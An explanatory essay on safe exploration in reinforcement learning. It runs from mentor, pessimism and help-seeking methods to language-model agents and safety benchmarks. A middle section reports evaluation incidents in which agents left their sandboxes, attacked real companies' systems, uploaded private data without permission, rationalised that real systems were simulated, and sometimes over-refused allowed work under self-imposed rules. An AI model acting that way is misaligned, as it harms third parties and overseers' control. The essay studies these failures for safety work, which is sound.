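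Local generalization, like the smoothness assumption behind safe sets, fails where danger begins abruptly, as it does for the must-finish robot at 80 square metres. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimetres. They answer that a good description of the situation would treat spots on either side of the jump as dissimilar. The robot's designer can calculate the limit of 80 and build it into the description. Where nobody knows the threshold, such a description would require the knowledge that the agent was supposed to learn.

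### An adviser who only has to be sane

Plaut and colleagues measure their agent against its mentor, so a mediocre mentor can lead to a mediocre agent. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) lets the agent do better than its adviser. She requires the adviser to be "sane": it must never take an action that leads into a trap, and it must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability. Its other choices may be poor.

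Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It chooses an action by posterior sampling, but before taking it, the agent checks every other hypothesis still on its list. If the adviser would never take that action under at least one of them, the action might be a trap, so the agent lets the adviser act instead.

Plain posterior sampling is reckless at the unmeasured door, and this check corrects that. A robot that samples the hypothesis that the room is small still favors going in. But there is a 20% probability that the room is large, and a sane adviser would never start a large room, so the robot hands the decision to the adviser. The check does not cover hypotheses that the agent has discarded because their probability fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 3%, the agent would ignore a 2% chance that the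 room was large.

Kosoy proves that the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), and the total loss of reward in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−3/4), where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ at 0.9999, the agent plans about 10,000 steps ahead. Ignoring constant factors, this gives 10 delegations and a loss equal to 1,000 steps of full reward, or a tenth of the total.

However, the bound on the loss also contains a factor that grows faster than the number of hypotheses. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and five actions, and the adviser takes the best action a tenth of the time. Even if ordinary mistakes do little damage and the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the agent must plan about 700 billion steps ahead before the bound on its loss falls to a tenth. The agent might do far better in practice, but the bound is too loose to help a designer when a building has many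 possible layouts.

### Assuming the worst

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter make the agent itself more cautious. Their pessimistic agent considers just enough of its most probable models of the world for their combined probability to exceed a level β, which the designer chooses. It judges each plan by the model in this set in which that plan does worst. It defers to a mentor when its own best plan looks worse than deferring.

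With β at 0.75, the robot considers only the rooms of 20 and 50 square metres, which together have a probability of 0.8. The worst result is 20 points, which is better than cleaning the hall, so it goes in. With β at 0.9, it has to include the large room, and the worst result becomes a loss of 200, so it cleans the hall or asks.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as high as the designer likes, never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The designer doesn't have to list these events. The agent's models must include a twin of the real world in which the first occurrence of the event ends all reward forever. Until the event happens, the twin predicts as well as the true model does, so no observation can favor the true model over it. An agent that keeps the twin among its models avoids the event. The theorem about agents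 that explore until they destroy themselves also uses an imaginary world, but in that world an untried action leads to endless reward.

This protection makes the agent more timid. If the twin starts with a thousandth of the true model's probability, β must be at least 0.999 for the agent to keep considering the twin. At that level, the agent must also consider any other model with a similar probability, such as one in which the floor of the hall gives way next week. A robot pessimistic enough to avoid every unlisted disaster may therefore find no plan acceptable and ask its mentor about everything, or, if it has no mentor, it may do nothing useful.

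Cohen and Hutter partly answer this objection with their other main result, a proof that the value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability that the agent defers falls to zero. Because the result is about the limit, the owner can't learn from it how many years of questions come first. Plaut and colleagues also class it as a guarantee that compares the agent with its mentor only from the state the agent has reached. The agent is also idealised, and its calculation is far beyond any real robot. The argument is most useful as a reason to let a mentor be the first to try anything new.

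A result about prediction suggests that some of this timidity is unavoidable. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) considers a learner that may decline to answer when an opponent might have tampered with the input. It proves that, for any α between 0 and 1, some opponent forces at least about T^α wrong answers or T^(1−α) needless refusals over T rounds. In a million rounds, a learner that keeps its wrong answers well below 32 may have to decline needlessly about 32,000 times, ignoring constant factors. None of these errors is irreversible, so the result is only an analogy for the robot.

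### When nobody is there to answer

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option to do nothing. The agent has a policy that works well in familiar situations, and in each round it either follows this policy or abstains. Following the policy earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount. The reward for following it changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. Abstaining earns 0 points, and the agent learns nothing from it.

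Liaw and Plaut prove that if an agent always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, its expected loss can be infinite. But an agent that always abstains can also do badly. Suppose all T situations lie at a distance T from anything familiar. Acting might earn 1 point every time, in which case abstaining gives up T points, or a single action might lose about L × T points. The agent can't find out which is true without risking that loss, so no algorithm does well in both cases.

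Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only inside a trusted region around the familiar situations, and stops acting wherever its results show that acting is harmful. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds ahead. If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average regret approaches zero, although the bound worsens exponentially with the number of features.

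For the cleaning robot, abstaining means staying in the hall. The robot could start with rooms like those it has already cleaned and accept slightly larger ones as the results come in. This is sensible if cleaning becomes gradually less worthwhile as rooms get larger. But the must-finish robot would see no decline before it passed the limit of 80 square metres.

### Learning to call for help

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested PAINT, a method that trains a classifier to estimate whether an agent can still get back from a state. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent counts as stuck and asks a person for a reset. The person puts it back at the start and labels the states it has visited since the last reset.

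The labelling takes little work because once the agent is stuck, every later state is stuck too. The person looks at the middle of the record and decides whether the agent could still have recovered there. This shows which half contains the step where the agent got stuck, and the person then checks the middle of that half, and so on. About 15 checks are enough to label a record of 25,000 steps. During training, the agent also receives a lower reward for entering a stuck state than for anything else it can do, so it learns to avoid such states.

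Xie and colleagues ran simulations of four tasks:

| Task | Irreversible mistake | Resets with PAINT | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falling into a trench | On a fixed schedule, every 500 steps | 3,260 |
| Moving a mug on a table | Dropping it out of bounds | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running at a set speed | Flipping onto its back | About 750 | 8,748 |

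On the mug and peg tasks, PAINT needed roughly one reset every 25,000 steps, up to 15 times fewer resets than earlier methods such as Leave No Trace. Another method, MEDAL, used only 10 resets because it could not request one early, but it made no meaningful progress. On the running task, PAINT needed about as many resets as a method that received a label at each of 3 million steps.

These results are good evidence that a person need not watch the robot all the time. They don't show that it avoids serious mistakes, since the agent usually asks for help after dropping the mug. The must-finish robot would likewise call for help from the middle of the ballroom. Xie and colleagues also warn that if stuck states first appear late in training, the classifier may mistake them for safe ones and delay the call. In the maze, the classifier made the opposite mistake and marked everything off the path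 to the goal as stuck. This helped with that task, but it could prevent a cleaning robot from learning about most of the building.

Later work has used real robots. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a learned model that watches a robot arm during training and predicts when an attempt will be unproductive. It then looks up a promising target from past interventions and steers the robot towards it. Across a variety of handling tasks, this raised the success rate and substantially reduced the number of human interventions. *UniIntervene* concludes that slow, unproductive exploration takes up more human effort on such tasks than catastrophic failure does. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), the learned model also decides when to hand back control and improves during training, but a person can still take over for safety. Both systems save human effort where failure does little harm, but a model that learns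 from past interventions has little to learn from if the first failure is fatal.

### What the person may get wrong

A guarantee that only compares the agent with its mentor doesn't ensure safety if the mentor is unsafe. If the caretaker's choices would strand the robot at one door in 100, the chance of getting through 1,000 doors is about 0.004%, but a robot that does equally badly has zero regret relative to the caretaker. Plaut and colleagues recognise this and think that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they think it may be better to abandon the application.

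The caretaker may not know the area of the room either. None of these mentors can answer "I don't know", so a designer has to add that answer and treat it as a refusal. A caretaker who guesses is worse than one who admits ignorance, because the robot will apply the guess to similar rooms. Asking a second person helps only if that person has a separate source of information, because two people reading the same outdated floor plan will make the same mistake.

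The answer may also come too late, because the robot uses charge while it waits at the door. If it uses half a unit per minute, an hour's wait uses up the 30 units it had to spare for the 50-square-metre room, and it would then enter a trap if it acted on a correct "yes". When the answer arrives, it has to recalculate whether it has enough charge. If no answer comes, it should clean the hall.

A person who merely watches may not step in at the right moment. *Q-OIL* (2026) divides human help into a decision about when to intervene and a policy for what to do then. Its model of when people intervene, which fitted records of real interventions, depends on the robot's progress as well as its current state. If people do judge by progress, they would see no reason to stop the must-finish robot in the large room, because the floor gets steadily cleaner until the battery runs out.

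In experiments with real robots, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of human interventions strongly affected how quickly training succeeded. In some uncertain states, letting the robot explore within safety limits often worked better than guiding it frequently. Under the recommended procedure, the operator does the whole task in the first three to five attempts. If the robot later goes badly wrong twice in the same place, the operator steps in earlier the next time. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. One person supervised all the training, so the procedure may suit other operators less well, and even that person could not follow it strictly.

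Answering questions also takes attention. The theory assumes a mentor with a fixed policy, who answers the last question as carefully as the first. With ten features, a robot that makes one decision a minute would ask about 256 questions in an eight-hour day at the rate in the table above. A tired caretaker may start to approve requests without looking. If the caretaker does this for one request in ten, and one room in five is large, the robot gets stranded in 2% of the rooms it asks about. Over 50 such rooms, the chance of at least one stranding is 64%.

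### Knowing when to ask

An agent that doesn't notice it is in an unfamiliar situation won't ask for help, however good its mentor is. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent measures the distance between situations perfectly, and they call detecting unfamiliar inputs a major open problem. A robot that compares camera images might treat a ballroom door as familiar because it has the same paint as an office door. It might also call the caretaker unnecessarily because somebody has moved a plant.

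*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for deciding when to act and when to hand control to an expert. The agents don't interact with the expert during training, and they are tested in changed environments. This is a realistic test for a robot that learned in a simulator. However, the experts are simulated, so the benchmark can't show how a person would cope with the questions.

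If the designer already knows that an action is irreversible, the robot doesn't need to detect unfamiliarity. It can ask before starting any must-finish room whose area it hasn't recorded, however ordinary the door looks, and store the answer under that door's number. In a building with 40 rooms, this takes 40 questions, provided the rooms' areas don't change. The rule is simple and doesn't overburden the caretaker, but it covers only the irreversible actions that somebody thought to list, so the robot wouldn't ask about an unlisted latch that locks behind it in the corridor.

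## Language-model agents that learn by acting on computer systems

Nobody can list every irreversible action open to an agent that types commands into a computer. Such an agent combines a language model, a program that predicts text, with tools for running commands, editing files or opening web pages. The model writes a request, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result comes back as more text. Developers first train the model on a large body of writing. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error, to improve its work on tasks such as repairing a faulty program.

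The agent never sees the whole state of the computers it works on, so *DORA Explorer* (2026) models its task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent chooses each action based on its past observations, actions and rewards. Whether a command is safe may depend on the hidden part of the state, just as the safety of entering a room depended on its area.

### How the training explores

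In a common method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, training on one task works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task several times. The model draws each piece of text at random from the probabilities it has calculated, so the attempts differ.
2. A grader, often a program that runs tests, scores each attempt.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
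4. It adjusts the model so that the choices made in attempts with a positive result become more likely and those made in the others become less likely.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. If two attempts pass, each pass gets 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one passes, it gets 2.65, so a rare success has the strongest effect on the model. This is useful when the success is a clever repair. But if the task is broken and the only passing attempt copied the answer from a machine the agent was not supposed to enter, the grader still records a pass, and training makes that route more likely.

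Unlike an epsilon-greedy robot, a language model rarely takes an action to which it assigns a low probability. This makes each attempt safer, but developers run many attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 includes a dangerous action, then 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks have a 99.8% chance of including at least one such action.

The agent also explores within a single attempt. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) counts an action as exploratory if it is a reasonable probe that changes what the agent knows, even if it is not part of the solution. Examples include looking through the files before knowing which ones matter and running a command whose failure reveals a missing tool. Repeating a failed idea without changing anything does not count. These probes are like the cleaning robot's look through the door, except that a command run to learn about a system may also change it.

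### What a fresh container can undo

Developers usually run each attempt in a container, an isolated environment that software creates from a saved copy and deletes afterwards. The agent therefore starts each attempt fresh, as a robot does in a simulator.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|
| Deleting files or breaking programs inside the container | Yes, the next attempt starts from a new copy |
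| Changing a file on someone else's server | Only if the owner notices and has a backup |
| Sending a message | No, the recipient may already have acted on it |
| Uploading private data | No, deleting the upload does not recall copies that others have made |

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a model had uploaded a file of research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The citation failed even though the upload had succeeded.

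All of this depends on the container being sealed. If someone leaves a network connection open by mistake, a command that reaches a stranger's server looks to the agent like any other command. A default rule of taking only reversible actions would not help, because to apply the rule the agent would have to know where the command takes effect.

### Real, permitted and in use

The agent may not know whether a system it can reach is real or a test copy. A good copy gives the same replies as the original, so the agent may be unable to tell from the replies alone which one it is using.

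The agent may also not know whether the system is in scope, meaning that the person who set the task has the right to let the agent use it and has done so. Scope depends on permission, so the agent can't discover it by probing a server. Somebody has to tell the agent, just as a caretaker tells the robot about a room.

Finally, the agent may not know who depends on the system. A database that looks abandoned may supply a clinic's appointment list every night, and an agent that deletes it during the day sees no sign of harm.

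Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a system is a test copy. Attacking it earns 1 point either way, but does L points of damage if the system is real. The expected value of attacking is 1 − 0.05L, so the agent should hold back if L is above 20. Damage to a real company is surely worse than failing 20 exercises. In training, however, the targets are copies, so attacks do no real damage and the reward may never include L. An agent that has learned to maximise such a reward would attack no matter how likely it thought the system was to be real.

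### The evaluation incidents of 2026

A developer's model can do harm during training, evaluation or deployment. Training changes the model in response to its results. An evaluation measures what the model can do, usually without changing it. In deployment, employees or customers use the model for their own work. The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened in evaluations, so they show how trained agents behave under uncertainty rather than harm done by training itself.

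Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to its assessment, every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. The agents therefore did not know at least two of the three facts, and they had false information about one.

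Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth, and they fit this explanation to different degrees:

- Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company in its written reasoning, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.
- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it found out otherwise, but in most of the reruns it carried on.
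- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that the system was real did not meaningfully change its actions, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop.

The Opus 4.7 case is good evidence that not knowing the scope can cause harm, because the model behaved differently when it had information about scope. The Mythos 5 case shows that ignorance is not the whole explanation. Anthropic showed the same replies, one at a time and without the earlier context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to judge that the replies came from a real system. The agent working on the task therefore had the evidence but did not give it proper weight. In some places, it had also noted that its next step would work whether the system was real or simulated.

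Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. In design terms, biased reasoning is a belief that shifts towards whatever lets the task continue, and recklessness is a decision rule that gives the fatal case too little weight. A better sensor would not correct either fault. A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives quotes Anthropic's own statement that the model recognised its action would be a real attack if the environment were real. The letter objects that the model then reasoned its way past a correct conclusion.

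Anthropic later rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The test therefore can't show how often they would have attacked a real system, and Anthropic is cautious about the result for this reason.

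In July, OpenAI's agents got round limits on internet access during cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that this happened during training, but Hürriyet Daily News and Anthropic describe it as a test. In another evaluation, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the evaluators had deliberately let it access.

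### From training to behaviour

Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. It found examples in records of reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on. The evidence about recklessness is stronger. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes deliberately training a model on 80 of the company's training environments that rewarded cheating or could easily have done so. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its container and attacked other organisations' systems to score well. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

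The comparison before and after training is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make an agent willing to do harm in unrelated tasks. The example of the eight attempts would lead one to expect this, although the effect spread well beyond the original tasks. However, another language model generated all the replies in these simulations, and Anthropic does not claim that cheating is the only cause.

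On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error during training to gain limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Of these cases, this one most resembles the cleaning robot's exploration, because the model was still learning from the results of its actions when it left the region its designers had meant to be safe.

On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour, covering both training and evaluation. The company warned that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often such behaviour happens.

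### Pauses and repairs

Both companies stopped some work after the July incidents, and OpenAI did so again in September.

| Developer and activity | What it paused | What it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, evaluations | External cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and internal ones briefly | Both, by 31 August |
| Anthropic, training | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Most training by 31 August, with some environments still waiting for review or a new monitor |
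| OpenAI, training in summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks | This training by 18 August, but not its largest planned run |
| OpenAI, training and internal use in September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Both on 1 October, after 11 days |

OpenAI's summer dates come from its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and those for the second pause from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but this delay doesn't belong in the table because Anthropic said the decision was independent of any incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

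Some of the changes give the agent better information. Anthropic now asks everyone who evaluates its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed. Evaluators must write these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An agent that reads the claim and then reaches the internet may resolve the contradiction by deciding that the internet is fake. The instruction remains correct whether or not the agent has access. Anthropic also asks evaluators to check that each exercise has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for one outside the allowed limits.

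Other changes work even if the agent's belief is wrong. Anthropic built a monitor for its evaluations that detects when an agent tries to leave the test environment. The monitor blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For training, Anthropic modified the monitor to avoid encouraging the model to evade it. This is necessary because a learning agent repeats whatever scores well, including an escape that the monitor missed.

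In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The long-term aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that such an argument is harder to make rigorous for AI because new behaviour appears as models become more capable. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

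These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) covers all stages. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and allows no live internet access. Once employees or customers use the model, it needs access to real systems to be useful, so safety depends more on the model's own behaviour.

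Before OpenAI resumed training in October, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI risks, found more flaws in a separate review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A sealed environment is thus a safe set in the earlier sense, and its reliability depends on the assumptions behind it.

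An agent trained only on isolated copies of systems also gets no practice in telling a real system from a copy. Letting it practise on real systems would be worse, but designers can build exercises in which the evidence is mixed and the right answer is to stop. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signals with no permitted solution, and has since added one to its checks before release.

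### Language models in a robot vacuum

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot built on the base of a robot vacuum. The robot had a camera, a laser scanner, a map and a charging dock. At each step, the model chose one action, such as driving a certain distance, taking a photograph or sending a message. There were six tasks, five covering parts of a butter delivery in an office and one covering the complete delivery. Each of six models attempted each task five times. For comparison, three people operated the same robot through a web page.

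In two of the tasks, the robot had to check a fact it could not assume. In one, the person who wanted the butter had left the place marked on the map. In the other, the robot had to wait until somebody confirmed they had taken the butter from its tray.

| Operator | Average over all six tasks | Noticed that the person had moved | Waited for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 0% | 20% |
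| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| People | 95% | 100% | 67% |

With five attempts per task, one success changes a model's score on that task by 20 percentage points, so the order of the leading models means little. The scores of zero for noticing that something was absent are more informative because they represent 30 failures in 30 attempts. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and the tests took place in one building.

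The most relevant result for safe exploration came by accident. The models tried to drive the robot down stairs until Sharrock and colleagues told them it had wheels. They then began to avoid stairs, but often failed to tell them from ramps. Inspecting a hazard is also safe only if the robot can do it from a safe position. In one case, the model moved the robot closer to take a photograph and warn people about the stairs, but controlled the movement so badly that the robot drove over the edge.

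The scoring did not always reward caution. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified the bag that probably contained the butter, but it turned the robot for a better view, got lost and gave no answer. This counted as a failure. Sharrock and colleagues consider it generally desirable to gather more information when uncertain, but an agent trained on such scores would learn to guess instead.

### Does prior knowledge make trial and error less necessary?

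A language model has already learned about many dangers from text, much as Amodei and colleagues recommended learning about tigers from a book. It can describe what happens to a robot on a staircase without having fallen down one. In Butter-Bench, one sentence about wheels taught the model what an ordinary learner might have needed many falls to learn. Opus 4.7 attacked less often when it had clues about permission. For dangers that people have written about, this knowledge gives a language model an advantage over an agent that starts with none.

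An agent that knows what is dangerous can still act unsafely if it is wrong about where it is. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model had to cross a grid containing lava. In one failed run, it correctly moved below the lava and to the right, but miscounted its column and turned up too early. It scored −55, against +40 for a successful run. *Aegis* (2025) attributes 27% to 30% of failures by three OpenAI models on ordinary computers to missing information that the agent needed to gather. Agents were often wrong about which folder they were working in, so they changed files in the wrong place.

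Several tests suggest that language models also explore poorly. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (early 2025) separates the reward an agent loses by not discovering something from the reward it loses by not using what it has found. It reports that on 5-by-5 grids, only three of the models tested lost less reward to poor exploration than an agent moving at random. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple programs that first explore and then use what they have learned beat language models on every task and at every limit on the number of tries. When searching for the highest point of a hidden landscape, the models often settled on a nearby peak and spent their remaining tries around it.

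Training models to complete tasks can make them explore less. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let models explore three text-based worlds without a task and measured the share of checkpoints they reached. After GRPO training on tasks, the share reached by Qwen3-4B, a small model, fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. A plausible reason is that exploring earns no reward in training unless it changes the task score.

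Larger models have shown better results. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tested how well agents could find a target on websites as more and more misleading items were added. The two strongest, from Anthropic and OpenAI, kept about 90% of their original success rate, while the others lost between 26% and 49% of theirs. Developers may therefore be able to largely train away poor exploration.

*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes isolating the problem by having a model cross a 19-by-21 grid. The model uncovers only the 5-by-5 area around itself but is always told its exact position, so its failures can't come from the kind of miscounting that led the other agent into the lava. The paper hypothesizes that showing the model a few worked examples will help it start exploring, but that conventional route-planning programs will stay more efficient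 as the maps grow.

Better exploration and broader knowledge would reduce the number of trials an agent needs, but they would not be enough for it to determine whether a particular server belongs to the exercise. General knowledge does not include that fact, and inspecting the server may not reveal it. The agent still needs a person or a reliable record to consult, or a rule to stop when it cannot find out.

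A rule to stop can also make an agent stop when it should continue. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 on open-ended research tasks, the model quit without running the experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions, according to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). Anthropic spokesman Edwin Arbus said that during long jobs Claude sometimes follows rules it has made for itself so strictly that it refuses actions it is allowed to take. Changes to the instructions and to the software around the model reduced these early stops, so at least part of the excess caution can be corrected without more training.

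## Testing whether an agent explores safely

To judge whether an agent explores safely, a tester has to keep several kinds of record from the first trial onwards and run enough trials to support the claim. Accident counts alone are not enough, because an agent that gives up early does no harm and would get a perfect score. The records have to start with the first trial because testing only the finished policy would miss any damage the agent did while learning.

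### What to record

For the cleaning robot, the tester should record:

- violations during training, and separately those afterwards
- the worst single harm
- the reward given up, compared with a robot that has the floor plan
- the time and charge spent on looking and asking
- the rooms that the robot never entered or measured.

The last three items show when an agent is too cautious. For example, a robot that always cleans the hall commits no violations but forgoes an average of 17 points per room.

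*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, includes a measure of violations during training. The measure is the amount by which the agent's cost per episode exceeds the limit, averaged over the whole of training and divided by the limit. If the limit is 25 and the agent's cost per episode is 75 in the first half of training and 10 in the second, the excess is 50 in the first half and 0 in the second, because episodes below the limit do not offset those above it. The average excess is 25, so the measure is 1.

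This measure still starts from the average harm per episode, and a low average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose one robot scuffs a wall on every job and loses 2 points each time. Another loses nothing on 99 jobs out of 100, but gets stranded on the other and loses 200. Both lose an average of 2 points per job. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) train an agent using conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes. Over the worst 5% of jobs, the first robot loses an average of 2 points and the second loses 40.

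However, a tester can calculate this figure correctly only if the disaster happens during the test. The second robot has a 37% chance of completing 100 jobs without getting stranded. Its worst recorded harm would then be zero, and it would look safer than the first.

### How many clean trials are enough

If a robot has probability p of a violation on each independent trial, the probability of n trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could be before this probability falls below 5%, the tester sets the expression equal to 0.05. This gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

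If an agent completes n trials without a violation, the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that its violation rate is below about 3/n. Thirty clean trials support a rate below about 10%, 300 support a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 are needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for a robot with a long working life, since it gives a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 jobs.

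A robot can also fail the test even when the claim is true. If its true violation rate is 1 in 3,000, it has a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a violation. The tester must not discard a failure and start again. A test that allows one violation needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim, and the tester has to choose that design before testing begins.

The calculation assumes that the robot's policy stays fixed, but the policy changes during learning. To test whether the learning itself is safe, each trial must be a complete training run from the beginning. Five clean runs, a common number in research papers, support only the claim that fewer than 45% of runs would include a violation. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few runs.) Ten clean runs lower this to 26%. Few designers can carry out thousands of training runs on a real robot, so the case for safe exploration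 usually needs a proof or a physical safeguard as well as a count of clean runs.

### Why trials in similar rooms count for less

Suppose the tester runs 3,000 trials by sending the robot to each of 30 rooms 100 times. If the outcome depends entirely on the room, these count as only 30 trials, and a clean record supports a rate below about 10%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would support. If outcomes in the same room have a correlation of only 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The result is equivalent to about 275 independent trials, so a clean record supports a rate below about 1.1%. Simulated rooms can also be alike in ways that are harder to notice, because they all lack anything the simulator's builder forgot to include.

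The tester can also save work by testing only large rooms, since only those can strand the must-finish robot. One room in five is large, so 3,000 random rooms would include about 600 large ones, and the tester can skip the other 2,400. If the robot strands itself in none of the 600, the rate is below 0.5% per large room, and therefore below 0.1% per job. The per-job figure holds only if the tester is right about how common large rooms are. If half the rooms were large, the same result would support only a rate below 0.25% per job.

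### From the island task to Safety-Gymnasium

In the island task of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a robot must cross an island to a goal without touching the water. Touching the water breaks the robot and ends the episode. The robot earns 50 points at the goal and loses 1 point per step. It always observes its distance from the nearest water, and that distance must stay above zero even during learning. The main safety measure is the total number of times the robot steps into the water during training.

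Two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to reach the goal but stepped into the water more than 100 times. Neither could treat their distance from the water as a constraint, so both ignored it. The published results leave out the worst-performing quarter of the 20 training runs. Leaving these runs out makes it easier to compare how well unstable algorithms learn, but a safety test should include them because they may contain the most serious harm.

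The same suite includes a lava world, which tests whether an agent copes with a changed layout. The agent trains on one map, with a bridge across a lake of lava, then is tested with the bridge one square higher or lower. A2C and Rainbow averaged −78.5 and −72.5 on the test maps. In some episodes the agent ran straight at the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) uses simulated robots with realistic physics to measure whether agents respect safety constraints while training. According to VentureBeat (2019), its robots, Point, Car and Doggo, must reach a goal, press a button or push an object in a cluttered space. Each unsafe action, such as running into the clutter, adds to a cost. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that introduced the suite, proposed constrained reinforcement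 learning as the standard framework.

Its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also includes tasks in which a robot must keep below a speed limit. Researchers usually allow a total cost of 25 per episode. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first checks which methods meet the cost limit, then compares reward only among those. This order is sensible because a high reward could otherwise make up for dangerous behaviour.

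None of these suites reproduces the decision at the unmeasured door. The island robot is given its distance from the water, and a cost budget of 25 allows repeated violations.

### Recent results for reward and cost

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) compares 11 methods on Safety-Gymnasium with the cost limit set to zero. The table gives the results for five of them on a hard task in which the Point robot has to reach goals among many hazards.

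| Method | Reward | Cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
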